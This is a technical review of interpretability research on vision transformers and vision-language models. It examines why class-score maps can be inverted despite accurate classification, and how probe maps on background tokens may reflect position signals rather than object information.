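Two of their measurements fit this view. One possible cause was CLIP's training objective, which scores each caption for an image relative to the other captions in the batch. The group trained a SigLIP model with a class token, using an objective that scores each image-caption pair separately. This model was still inverted, although its $A$ of 22.5% was higher than the 3.4–11.3% of comparable models trained with CLIP's objective. Across 29 models of different sizes and amounts of training, more training tended to strengthen the inversion, so insufficient training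 is an unlikely cause. For the B/16 size, $A$ fell from 13.8% with the smallest dataset and shortest training to 2.2% with the largest and longest, though the trend was less regular in other sizes.

Which position is right depends partly on what the map is for. CLIP Surgery is useful for outlining objects. On PASCAL Context, it reached an overlap of 29.3%, compared with 22.4% for an earlier training-free method. It is less suitable for finding where CLIP encodes an object. Li and colleagues present the repaired map as an explanation of the original model because the weights are unchanged, but the parallel path produces tokens that CLIP doesn't compute when it matches an image with a caption. The original map, inverted or not, is therefore the relevant one for finding where CLIP encodes an object, and the permissible-solution view is the safer starting point.

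### Evidence in the few highest-scoring tokens

$S_{\text{obj}}$ is an average, so it can hide large differences between tokens on the same object. Goldberg and colleagues found that only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept clearly stood out from those in images without it. Unlike class-token readouts, their probes were trained on individual patch tokens with human labels.

The group then tested how many of an object's tokens a detector should rely on. They set the threshold so that a chosen fraction of the tokens showing the concept scored above it, and counted the concept as present if any token in the image scored above it. For most concepts in Llama 3.2 Vision, a vision-language model, detection worked best with a fraction of 5–10%, because lower thresholds caused more false alarms. The group calls the tokens above such a threshold SuperActivators.

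They explain the pattern with a simplified version of the attention heads mentioned earlier, which read and write a concept along the same direction. The score of token $i$ then changes from one layer to the next as follows:

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_i s_j)}{\sum_m \exp(\gamma s_i s_m)}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A token with a high score attends mainly to other tokens with high scores, and gains more from them. Suppose that both constants are 1 and that there are 22 patches, with scores of 2, 1 and twenty zeros. After one layer the 2 becomes 3.42, the 1 becomes 1.58 and each zero becomes 0.14. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.84, and the gap below them from 1 to 1.44. Over many layers the effect eventually fades, because attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens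 and all high-scoring tokens receive nearly the same update. In real models, disabling heads of this type reduced the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

A patch's high score can come partly from other patches, because attention moves information between them. In the example, the top token gained 1.42 points through attention, some of it from another patch, and the twenty background tokens rose above zero even though their own patches contained no evidence of the feature.

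The group also used the SuperActivators to trace a concept back to the input. For each image, they averaged these tokens and used nine existing methods to find which parts of the input made the model's tokens resemble that average. For all nine methods, the resulting heat maps on COCO agreed with human outlines at least as well as those based on the general concept vector, which had F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.49.

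### Reading image tokens with a language model's vocabulary

In a vision-language model, the logit lens can attach a word to each image token. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP vision transformer, in *Reading Images Like Texts*. They coloured each patch according to whether its top word belonged to a list for some object, such as "bear", "paw" and "nose". The coloured regions looked more like the objects' shapes when the image tokens came from deeper layers of the vision transformer. They showed this with examples and did not score the maps against outlines. In 50 photographs, words for colours and textures were most frequent around layer 15, and in later layers most of the words were names of objects.

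*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) used a three-step method, the Visual Evidence Lens, to measure how well class-token readouts match object locations in 6,074 photographs. Annotators had marked objects in the photographs and listed their colour, material and shape.

1. At each layer of the language model, rank the whole vocabulary for each image token, and record what fraction of it ranks below the object's name.
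2. Take the median of these fractions over the tokens inside the object's box, and another over the tokens outside.
3. Train a logistic regression on the medians from all layers to distinguish inside from outside.

The group reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier scores a random inside example higher than a random outside one. The AUC was 0.90 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL, where guessing would give 0.5. A baseline that used the highest probability of the object's name, instead of its rank, got 0.53 and 0.58. The better way to summarize a region's tokens differed between the models. In preliminary tests on Qwen, the highest-scoring token in each region separated inside from outside better than the median did (0.89–0.92 against 0.83–0.87), which fits the findings of Goldberg and colleagues. On LLaVA the median was better.

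However, an AUC of 0.90 doesn't establish that the object's name ranks higher inside the box. The logistic regression learns the sign of each layer's weight, so an inverted map, in which the name consistently ranks lower inside the box, would score just as well. The examples from LLaVA, in which tokens on a plate yield "plate", "white" and "round", suggest that the name does rank higher there. LLaVA-1.6 also uses a CLIP vision transformer, so an inverted class-token readout doesn't necessarily prevent the language model from associating the object's name with the right patches.

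The second part of the Visual Evidence Lens tests whether tokens inside the box favour the correct colour, material or shape over the alternatives, and its AUC was between 0.87 and 0.97. Using both parts, Veikherman and colleagues estimated that the necessary information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The bounds assume that images with noise added to the object adequately represent images whose information the model failed to encode. Heavy noise on the object reduced detection in LLaVA's errors from 86.5% to 10.4%, so the readout depends on the object's pixels. Increasing the text tokens' attention to the object's box corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the lens had found the evidence, and 12% of the others.

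### What agreement with an outline leaves open

A map can follow an object's outline closely even when the background tokens also encode the object, because the difference between average scores on the object and the background does not measure how much information the background tokens hold. Schaffer and colleagues found that a ViT-B/32 classifier's average score was higher on the object than on the background in 97.5% of images. But in the ViT-B/32 that Vilas and colleagues studied, 56.2% of background tokens ranked the correct class first.

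When Vilas and colleagues removed the background, far fewer of the object's tokens identified its class, so part of what those tokens had encoded came from their surroundings. A readout that matches the object's outline therefore doesn't show that the evidence came from the object's pixels.

A high $A$ also does not show that the map is specific to the class. $A$ uses only the correct class's score, and the object's patches might score higher for every class. Li and colleagues found a related problem in CLIP, where the map for an empty text closely resembled the maps for the names of objects in the image. Comparing the maps for "dog" and "teapot" on the same photograph would show how much of the pattern is specific to dogs.

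Finally, photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. A map that was brighter in the centre of every photograph, regardless of content, would often give the object a higher mean score than the background. The position signal in the patch tokens could produce such a map, and comparing it with the object's outline isn't enough to distinguish it from a map that responds to the object.

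## Theory and synthetic training: why an accurate model can give an inverted map

Comparing maps with outlines shows which models have inverted maps, but it doesn't explain how those models can still classify accurately. The explanation depends on what the output head takes as input. If the head takes the average of the patch tokens, the average of the scores on the map exactly equals the model's output. If it takes only the class token, training doesn't determine how the head scores a patch.

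### Heads that use the average of the patch tokens

A linear head's score for the average of the final patch tokens, $\bar h$, equals the mean of its scores for the individual tokens. For example, a head with weights $w = (1, -1)$ and offset $b = -0.5$ scores the three patch tokens (4, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2) as 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which average 0.5. The average token, (2, 1), also scores 0.5.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) built class activation mapping on this identity in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They used convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer gives a grid of vectors much like patch tokens. They replaced the final layers with an average and one linear layer, set the offset to zero, and plotted the class score at every grid position. To get a box around the object, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and enclosed the largest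 connected region. With a few extra rules for choosing boxes, their best network, trained without boxes, had a localisation error of 37.1% on an ImageNet test, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes.

Zhou and colleagues expected each unit in the grid to respond to a pattern within its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. In a standard vision transformer, the receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on.

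*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* interprets the identity as multi-instance learning, in which only whole bags of examples have labels. Here the image is the bag and the patch tokens are the examples. The paper tested whether such training can teach a network about single objects. Each synthetic image contained three to five symbols from 20 classes, and its label gave the class of one symbol picked at random. The image doesn't show which one was picked, so the best possible accuracy is about 26%, which both a convolutional network and a small vision transformer reached. Yet when applied to single grid cells, the head gave the class of a symbol in that cell for 94% of the occupied cells in the convolutional network and 63% in the transformer.

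The transformer's figure fell from 63% after 32 epochs to 35.5% after 74. The paper attributes the transformer's weaker result to a light training recipe. But the identity held exactly at both points, so it can't be what keeps the evidence on the objects.

The identity also requires a linear head. In the paper, replacing a convolutional network's linear head with a three-layer one raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.5% to 71.4%, but reduced the share of cells in the object's box that were classified correctly from 52.8% to 16.3%.

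### What the identity leaves open

The identity applies to tokens after attention has mixed them, so a patch's share of the score may come from pixels outside that patch. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* treats the tokens as independent examples only as a working assumption. In Swin and MaxViT, two classifiers with attention, the correct class ranked first in at least one background cell in about 90% of ImageNet photographs. With the object masked, the figure fell to 36–38%. The drop suggests that much of the background's evidence came from the object, though masked photographs also differ from those the models were trained on.

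Mixing can even invert the map without changing the answer. Suppose that one more attention step gives all patches equal weight and adds $c\,\bar h$ to every token. The average token becomes $(1+c)\,\bar h$, so a head with weights $w/(1+c)$ gives the same score for the image as before. If $s_i$ is the old score of patch $i$ and $\bar s$ the average score, the new score of the patch is

$$s_i' = \bar s + \frac{s_i - \bar s}{1+c}$$

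With $c = -3$, the scores 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5 in the example become −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. They still average 0.5, but the patch with the most evidence now has the lowest score. An exact decomposition of the answer therefore does not guarantee an aligned map.

### Heads that use only the class token

With a class token, the patch scores in the map don't have to sum to the class score. Suppose the patch tokens in the second-to-last layer encode the evidence for a class along a direction $u$, and the last attention step multiplies what it passes to the class token by a matrix $M$. Training then favours a large $w \cdot Mu$, because the head receives the evidence along $Mu$. The map applies $w$ directly to the patch tokens, so it depends on $w \cdot u$. If $M$ reverses the sign of $u$, the model classifies well when $w \cdot u$ is negative, and the object's patches score low.

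Gao, Wan and colleagues (2021) recognised part of this problem early. In *TS-CAM*, they called the patch tokens of such models "semantic-agnostic", meaning that the tokens don't distinguish between classes. They replaced the head with a small convolutional layer that scores every patch, and trained the model on the average of those scores, which brings back the averaging design. But "semantic-agnostic" was too strong a term. They started from DeiT-S, and Schaffer and colleagues later found strongly inverted maps at that model size, which can only occur if the patch tokens carry information about the object.

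### A toy transformer with three kinds of map

Schaffer and colleagues proved the argument for a task simple enough to solve exactly. An image is a list of $N$ numbers. One position, picked at random, holds an object, and the others hold background noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The object belongs to one of $K$ classes. Class $i$ has probability $\pi_i$, and its objects are normally distributed with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The model has to name the object's class.

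For the number $z_n$ at position $n$, define

$$\psi_{i,n} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{z_n}{\sigma}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{z_n-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Up to a constant factor, $e^{\psi_{i,n}}$ is how many times more likely $z_n$ is as an object of class $i$ than as background. Since the object could be anywhere, the best classifier sums this quantity over all positions to get $v_i = \sum_n e^{\psi_{i,n}}$, and gives class $i$ a probability proportional to $\frac{\pi_i}{\sigma_i} v_i$.

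A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly:

1. The embedding turns $z_n$ into a token with $K+1$ entries, $(1, e^{\psi_{1,n}}, \dots, e^{\psi_{K,n}})$. The class token starts as $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$.
2. Queries and keys use only the first entry, which is 1 in every token. Each token therefore gives all $N+1$ tokens the same attention weight, $1/(N+1)$.
3. The value matrix is the identity multiplied by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a free number. Attention thus adds $\alpha v_i$ to the entry for class $i$ in every token.
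4. The head divides that entry by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i = \log(\pi_i/\sigma_i)$.

The class token started with zeros in its class entries, so it now contains $\alpha v_i$, while a patch token contains $e^{\psi_{i,n}} + \alpha v_i$. The head gives them the scores

$$s_{\text{class token}} = \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad s_n = \log\left(v_i + \frac{e^{\psi_{i,n}}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

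The map depends on $\alpha$, although the model's answer does not. If $\alpha$ is positive, patches with more evidence score higher. If $\alpha$ is −1 or lower, they score lower. (Between −1 and 0, the logarithm can be undefined.) As the magnitude of $\alpha$ grows, the last term approaches zero and the map becomes flat. The loss depends only on the answer, so it is the same whichever of these maps the model produces.

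### A worked case

Take two equally likely classes with means 2 and −2, and let all variances be 1. Then $\psi_{1,n} = 2z_n - 2$ and $\psi_{2,n} = -2z_n - 2$. The image is (0.5, 2, −0.5), with an object of class 1 in the second position. The evidence for class 1 at the three positions is 0.37, 7.39 and 0.05, or 7.81 in total. For class 2 the total is 0.42. The model therefore gives class 1 a probability of 7.81/8.23, or 95%, whatever $\alpha$ is. These are the scores for class 1, without $\beta_i$, which is the same for both classes:

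| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 (object) | Patch 3 | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 2.10 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| $\alpha = -1$ | 2.01 | −0.87 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| $\alpha = -100$ | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

With $\alpha = -1$, attention subtracts 7.81 from every token's entry for class 1. The class token holds −7.81, and the head divides by −1 to recover the right total. The object's token holds 7.39 − 7.81 = −0.42, which the head turns into log 0.42 = −0.87. The map is inverted because the head's sign has to match what attention adds to the class token, while each patch token also keeps its original content with its sign unchanged.

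The theorem is about averages over images. In a single image, a background number may by chance look more like the class than the object does, which reverses the order of those two patches.

### Which solution training finds

Schaffer and colleagues chose the toy model's weights by hand, so the theorem doesn't say whether training would ever find the inverted version. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, studied training on a related task, where one token at an unknown position determines the output. Their model finds this token with a direction $k$ and reads its value with a direction $v$:

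$$\sum_\ell \mathrm{erf}(\lambda\, X_\ell \cdot k)\; X_\ell \cdot v$$

Here $X_\ell$ is the token at position $\ell$, $\lambda$ is a positive constant, and erf is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. They proved that, from almost any starting point in a restricted set, gradient descent reaches either the correct pair of directions or the same pair with both signs reversed. Both pairs produce identical outputs, but reversing the signs would also reverse the sign of a map of $X_\ell \cdot v$.

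This result doesn't apply to ordinary attention, because the symmetry comes from replacing softmax with erf. Softmax weights are always positive and largest for the best match, so reversing $k$ would select the wrong tokens.

Schaffer and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary small vision transformers, with 12 layers and 24 entries per token. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 by 8 object at a random position. The model divided each image into 100 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. For the classifiers, the objects came from 10 or 20 classes, each with its own average pattern. For the contrastive models, which imitate CLIP, each image came with a vector in place of a caption, and both the object and the vector depended on the same hidden variable.

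The group varied task difficulty and noise strength, giving 66 set-ups for classifiers and 81 for contrastive models, and trained a model on each set-up with three random seeds. All 198 classifiers and 232 of the 243 contrastive models converged. The most important factor was the ratio of the object's variation to the background's, defined as the square root of the ratio of their average variances per pixel value.

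| Object-to-background ratio | Classifiers | Contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 (strong noise) | Mostly aligned | Mostly inverted |
| Near 1 | Mostly unexplainable | Mostly aligned |
| Well above 1 (weak noise) | Mostly inverted | Mostly inverted |

Almost all classifiers were close to 100% accurate at both extremes of the ratio, where the maps were most clearly aligned or inverted, so failed training doesn't explain the inversions. The noise was independent of the object, which also rules out scenery that typically appears with it. The trends were the same when the group gave each class its own pattern of variation, and when it halved the number of layers in the contrastive models.

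The ratio changed the odds of each outcome but did not determine it. In one contrastive set-up, training with three seeds on the same data distribution and architecture produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. Checking one trained model is therefore weak evidence about a retrained copy. Some classifiers also had aligned maps for one group of classes and inverted maps for another.

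These experiments don't explain the maps of large pretrained models. All 41 image-and-caption models in the group's survey gave inverted maps, which would be very unlikely if the sign were random. Something must make inversion more likely, but the ratio is only a candidate. Photographs have structured backgrounds that often occur with the object, and nobody has measured an equivalent ratio for them.

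### How far the theorem reaches

One of several differences between the toy model and real ones is that its head takes a logarithm, whereas real heads are usually linear. Schaffer and colleagues show that without the logarithm the model still picks the same class and ranks the patches in the same order, but its probabilities are no longer exact. In the worked case, the object's lead over patch 1 without the logarithm is $3.51/\alpha$, so the map is inverted for every negative $\alpha$.

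The toy model also needs tokens with one more entry than there are classes, which would be 1,001 entries for ImageNet, while ViT-B tokens have 768. But the extra entries are there to make the classifier optimal. With a linear head, the sign can change for tokens of any length, as in the averaging example with two entries.

Depth is a more serious limitation. Marion and colleagues point out that looking only at the class token's output is a valid simplification for one attention layer but not for several, because every token's output then feeds the next layer. The theorem covers patch tokens after the last attention step, where the loss can't constrain them. The loss does constrain them in earlier layers, and the argument about $w \cdot Mu$ shows only that this constraint needn't produce an aligned map.

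### Probes fitted on object patches

The theorem also concerns the model's own head. A probe fitted on object patches might seem safer, because its training fixes the sign on the object. We can test this in the toy model, where, after attention, the object's evidence appears in its own token multiplied by $1+\alpha$ and in every background token multiplied by $\alpha$.

If $\alpha$ is positive, both factors are positive and the object's is larger, so the map is aligned. If $\alpha$ is between −1 and 0, the new probe corrects the inversion because the factor on the object is still positive. The probe therefore gives the evidence a positive weight, while the model's own linear head would give it a negative one. If $\alpha$ is exactly −1, the object's token contains no evidence from its own patch, so the probe has nothing to learn from.

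Below −1, the probe gives an inverted map again. With $\alpha = -2$, the object's evidence has a factor of −1 in its own token and −2 in the background. In the worked case, the three tokens have the following entries:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 (object) | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for class 1 | −15.25 | −8.22 | −15.56 |
| Entry for class 2 | −0.79 | −0.84 | −0.47 |
| Class 2 minus class 1 | 14.46 | 7.39 | 15.09 |

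A probe trained on object tokens to tell class 1 from class 2 would learn that a strongly negative entry for class 1 indicates class 1. The last row shows the score of the simplest such probe, where positive means class 1. The probe classifies the object correctly but scores both background patches about twice as high as the object.

Held-out accuracy on object tokens would reveal an inverted map only when $\alpha$ is close to −1, where the object's evidence is weak compared with the noise from other patches. A more reliable safeguard is to add background patches from the same images to the training set, labelled as background, because an inverted map would then increase the probe's training error. Schaffer and colleagues tested the models' own heads and probes trained on class tokens, so their results don't show whether probes fitted on object patches fail this way in real models.

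## Controlled images: probes fitted on object patches and applied to the background

A transferred probe is easier to check on synthetic images, because the researcher decides what every patch shows. When Cui and colleagues took their probes that predict the order of three objects and applied them to the empty background, the predictions formed stripes. The stripes could come from object information that attention moved into the background tokens, or from those tokens' own position signal.

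### Stripes across the background

The three items in each row or column are the same size and evenly spaced. In the simplest set, they are squares of different colours. Two other sets use coloured shapes and pictures of objects such as an apple or a key.

The group fitted two linear probes on object tokens taken just after the connector. One distinguished left, middle and right in the rows, and the other distinguished the three heights in the columns. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the objects in held-out images.

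For a row of squares, the probe also labeled background tokens above and below the left square "left", and the other two squares had similar vertical stripes. For a column of squares, the stripes were horizontal. The stripes appeared in Gemma-3-4b, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B.

They also appeared in several other kinds of image:

- When the three squares lay on a diagonal, a new probe for Qwen2-VL-7B reached 100% accuracy on held-out squares, and its stripes ran diagonally.
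- In grids of two by two and three by three shapes, the label of each shape extended to the tokens around it.
- Replacing the white background with any of 15 realistic ones made no difference to the pattern.
- What'sUp is a set of photographs that each show one object next to another, such as a book beside a chair. The group merged pairs of them into scenes with three objects, drew boxes around the objects and fitted probes on the tokens inside. The stripes appeared here too.

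Cui and colleagues concluded that information about the order of the objects is spread across the background tokens. The stripes are robust, but a much simpler probe would also produce them.

### A probe that uses only the column number

Suppose that every token contains its own column number $c$ along some direction, and nothing else that helps. In Qwen2-VL-7B's grid of 12 by 12 tokens, each square is two tokens wide, with gaps of two tokens. If the row of squares is centred, the squares fill columns 1–2, 5–6 and 9–10, counting from zero, and their centres $m_k$ are 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5. A probe can then label each token by the nearest centre, using the scores

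$$s_k = m_k\,c - \frac{m_k^2}{2}$$

This is minus half the squared distance to the centre, without the term $c^2/2$, which is the same for all three labels. The scores are linear in $c$, so a linear probe can compute them. In column 3, "left" scores 3.375 and "middle" 1.375. In column 4, "left" scores 4.875 and "middle" 6.875. The labels change between columns 3 and 4 and again between columns 7 and 8, giving three vertical stripes, each four tokens wide.

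This probe classifies every object token correctly. Its predictions would form the same three stripes on an empty white image, because it uses no information about the squares.

The same reasoning applies to the diagonals and grids. If the centres lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the score depends only on the sum of the row and column numbers. Tokens with the same sum form diagonal bands that cross the line of squares, and Cui and colleagues define their diagonal stripes by such sums or differences. In a grid of shapes, the nearest-centre rule gives a rectangular block around each shape. The What'sUp objects vary in size and exact location, but the left object is still on the left. In all these cases, a token's location nearly determines its label, so we can't tell from the recurring stripes whether the background tokens contain information about the objects.

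### Stripes before and after attention

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at tokens before attention has mixed them. At each layer of two models' vision transformers, Cui and colleagues fitted a new probe on the squares and applied it to all tokens. The table gives the probe's accuracy on held-out squares and the mean probability it assigns to a square's label, both on background tokens in the square's columns and on tokens elsewhere.

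| | Gemma-3-4b: accuracy | Same columns | Elsewhere | Qwen2-VL-7B: accuracy | Same columns | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 29.4% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Layer 5 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 91.3% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Layer 10 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.23 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Gemma's vision transformer adds a learned position vector to each token at the input. At layer 0, no attention step has run, so a background token contains information only from its own white pixels and this vector, not from the squares. The stripes already appear at this layer and are stronger than in the two later layers. At layer 0, they must therefore come from the position vector.

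(The "elsewhere" values are not separate evidence. The three probabilities at each token sum to one, so their average over all tokens and labels is exactly one third. A high value in a square's own columns therefore forces a lower one in the rest of the image.)

Mannes and colleagues found a similar pattern inside four ViT-B models with added position vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each token as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Of the 3,840 features in each model, 18 to 24 responded mainly to particular rows or columns. In the model they studied most closely, nearly all of these features covered a band one or two tokens wide, and together the bands covered the grid in order. The bands stayed in the same place when the photograph changed from cockatoos to a volcano and when the researchers shuffled the patches. A probe that has to distinguish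 columns can use such features directly, and its map will have vertical stripes for any image.

Qwen2-VL-7B is harder to interpret. It uses rotary encoding, so at layer 0 a square's token contains only colour, and the probe performs at chance. The stripes form over the first five layers and are fully developed by layer 10. Attention has run by then, so it could have carried information from the squares to the background. Cui and colleagues suggest that tokens in line with an object attend to it in similar ways, which would move information along rows and columns. They also describe the stripes in both models as consistent with a by-product of how position becomes available to attention, a weaker claim than their main conclusion.

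However, rotary models also build up a position signal over their first few layers without an object to supply it. The models that Mannes and colleagues studied use separate rotations for rows and columns. When the group switched off the row rotations, probes for the row fell to chance, while probes for the column lost at most seven percentage points. Such a position signal would give a column probe vertical stripes at about the same depth as in Qwen, so the timing fits both explanations.

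### One location with two labels

Cui and colleagues ran a better test by moving the squares. They made two layouts of three squares, one shifted to the left and one to the right, so that the last square of the first layout lies exactly where the first square of the second layout does:

| Location, from left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 (shared) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout shifted left | left | middle | right | – | – |
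| Layout shifted right | – | – | left | middle | right |

A square at location 3 can have either of two labels, and its location and colour don't determine which. The probe needs information about where the other squares are.

The group first trained one probe per layer on both layouts together. A probe that uses position alone can reach 83.3% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, because it can get five of the six combinations of layout and square right, missing only one of the two at the shared location. Gemma's probe reached 80.8% at layer 0 and Qwen's reached 81.3% at layer 5. Both are close to this limit, so neither overall accuracy requires any knowledge of the other squares. At layer 10, accuracy was 99.3% for Gemma and 99.9% for Qwen, well above what position alone allows. The probability of the correct label at the shared location also increased over the layers in both models.

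This is good evidence that attention brings information about the other squares into a square's tokens, but it doesn't show that the model records each object's place in the order. A single fact about the whole image, such as whether the squares lie mostly on the left or the right, would be enough to explain the result. The probe could add a score for location to a score for layout. Location alone determines the label at locations 1, 2, 4 and 5, and at location 3 the layout score would determine whether the label is "left" or "right".

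The group then trained probes on the left-shifted layout alone and tested them on the other layout. On the training layout, all the probes were 100% accurate except the one at Qwen's layer 0, which was 51% accurate. On the other layout, accuracy across the tested layers was 0–10% in Gemma and 17–60% in Qwen, whereas a probe that used only relative order would be right every time.

These probes relied heavily on absolute position. A probe that uses only absolute position must mislabel the shared square, so its accuracy can't exceed 67%, and every result is below that limit. Qwen's higher figures may reflect some relative information, but absolute position alone could produce them. The jointly trained probes found relative information in the tokens, so the failure here doesn't show that it is missing. With only one layout in training, absolute position already predicts every label, so a probe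 can fit the training data without using relative information.

Gemma's 0% at layer 0 is worse than guessing, and worse than a simple column scale would predict. A probe that extended such a scale would label all three squares in the right-shifted layout "right" and be correct for the last one, but the actual probe got that one wrong too. Its predictions beyond its training squares were therefore unreliable even for telling left from right, and the same could be true of any map that applies a probe far from its source tokens.

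The original stripe maps came from probes trained on a single layout, the kind that failed this test. For the jointly trained probes, Cui and colleagues report scores only on the squares and do not map the background. Background maps would help to settle what the stripes mean. If the background tokens above the shared location changed from "right" to "left" when the other squares moved, those tokens would have to contain information about the other squares. If they kept the same label, a position signal would be the better explanation. When the group later replaced tokens, the model's answers changed more reliably if the replacements covered whole stripes. This indicates that the language model uses position in the background, but it could be absolute position, relative order or both.

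Cui and colleagues also fitted probes on everyday photographs from COCO, where objects can appear anywhere. For Qwen2-VL-2B, a probe trained to identify which of two objects was on the left reached 89.1% on held-out examples and, without retraining, 92.4% on What'sUp scenes. An object's position in the image still helps the probe, because the left object of a pair is usually in the left half. If two objects were placed independently and evenly along a row, a rule that labels each object by the half of the image it is in would be right 75% of the time. Pairs with an obvious left-right relation lie further apart than that, so the rule would probably do better on them. Without the rule's accuracy on the COCO pairs, it's hard to say how much of the 89.1% comes from relative order.

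### Images with no preferred direction

In ordinary photographs, a probe can partly infer position from content, because sky is usually at the top and neighbouring patches look alike. A smooth probe map therefore doesn't prove that there is a position signal. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, measured the effect of neighbouring patches looking alike as a rank correlation between how similar two tokens are and how close their patches lie. In an untrained network with no position encoding, the correlation was already 0.57–0.64. Shuffling the patches reduced it to almost zero in trained networks without position encoding, but not in networks trained with a normal position encoding.

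Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, avoided the problem by using images with no preferred direction: 100 electron microscope pictures of materials, 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of random noise. They fitted a linear regression on only about 2.5% of the patches to predict the horizontal and vertical coordinates from the final tokens, and tested it on the others. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression explains. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative value is worse than that.

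| Model | Position encoding | Microscope pictures | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Added vectors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, small | Rotary | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Masked autoencoder | Added vectors | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B classifier | Added vectors | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| CLIP | Added vectors | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | Rotary | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

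DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of images. The three models with strong position signals learned without labels, while the others trained on labels or captions. The position encoding scheme mattered less, since the groups with strong and weak signals each include a rotary model. Segment Anything, which was trained on labelled outlines, was an exception, scoring 0.77 on the microscope pictures. It began as a masked autoencoder, so the signal may be left over from that stage, or outlining objects may require it.

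The low scores don't prove that classifiers discard position. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patches and used many more tokens in their tests of three ViT-B classifiers with different training recipes. Linear probes at the input to the last layer predicted a token's exact cell in 8.1%, 35.3% and 91.3% of cases, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Classifiers with the same architecture can evidently differ a great deal, so researchers need to measure the position signal in the model they are studying.

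Pawlowsky and colleagues also looked at single entries of the DINOv2 tokens. A few increased steadily from one side of the image to the other or outwards from the centre, almost like coordinates, and the pattern was much the same for a satellite photograph as for a metal alloy. A probe that gives weight to one of these entries adds the same gradient to every map. Setting the four most position-dependent entries to zero barely helped, lowering $R^2$ on the microscope pictures from 0.86 to 0.84, because the other 380 entries still contained most of the information.

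To test which encodings allow such gradients, the group trained a single attention layer to turn one fixed grid of random numbers into coordinates. This worked with added vectors and with rotary encoding, but failed with no position encoding and with ALiBi, a scheme that reduces the attention between two patches in proportion to their distance. The group then replaced DINOv2's position vectors with a version of ALiBi that measures distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined, which leaves no border as a reference point. They fine-tuned this model to reproduce the original tokens. $R^2$ on the microscope pictures fell to −0.06, while linear probes for outlining objects in photographs worked about as well as before. Much of the position signal in DINOv2 is therefore unnecessary for that task, although the new model performed worse on large objects.

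A position signal also caused errors when Pawlowsky and colleagues labelled materials in microscope images of battery electrodes. They used a common method in materials science, marking a few spots in an image and letting a classifier label the rest. The classifier used standard image filters combined with tokens from several models. With DINOv2, it failed to find some materials in whole regions of the image, such as the centre or the bottom. With the ALiBi version, its labels were much more even. The labelled spots, filters and classifier settings were the same, so the difference came from the tokens. The labels were deliberately sparse and far apart, and the group notes that more labels, placed closer together, can improve the results with the other models.

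### Exact cells and rough location

Studies seem to disagree on how far through the layers position information lasts, partly because they measure position at different levels of precision. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found clearly higher probe accuracy in DINOv2 than in a supervised ViT-B in layers 5 to 8, before both fell to about 20%. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that the $R^2$ for coordinates stayed roughly constant through the layers of DINOv2. These results are compatible because a token can lose the detail that distinguishes column 6 from column 7 and still encode that it lies left of centre. This rough location is enough for a three-way probe for left, middle and right, and for a misleading gradient to appear in a probe map.

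The form of the position signal also differs between models. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* plotted the average token at each position along the three main directions of variation. In DINOv2, these averages formed a slightly curved sheet in every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the supervised model, the sheet had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. The main position effect on a probe map from such a model would be a gradient along one axis, while DINOv2 could produce gradients in any direction.

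Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, fitted linear classifiers at every layer to predict each image token's row and column, training on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and testing on 10,000 others. In two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL-3.5, position was easy to decode early in the vision transformer but had largely disappeared by its last layers. After the connector, the signal was strong mainly at the four corners. It rose again inside the language model, peaking around layers 12 and 13 in the LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL.

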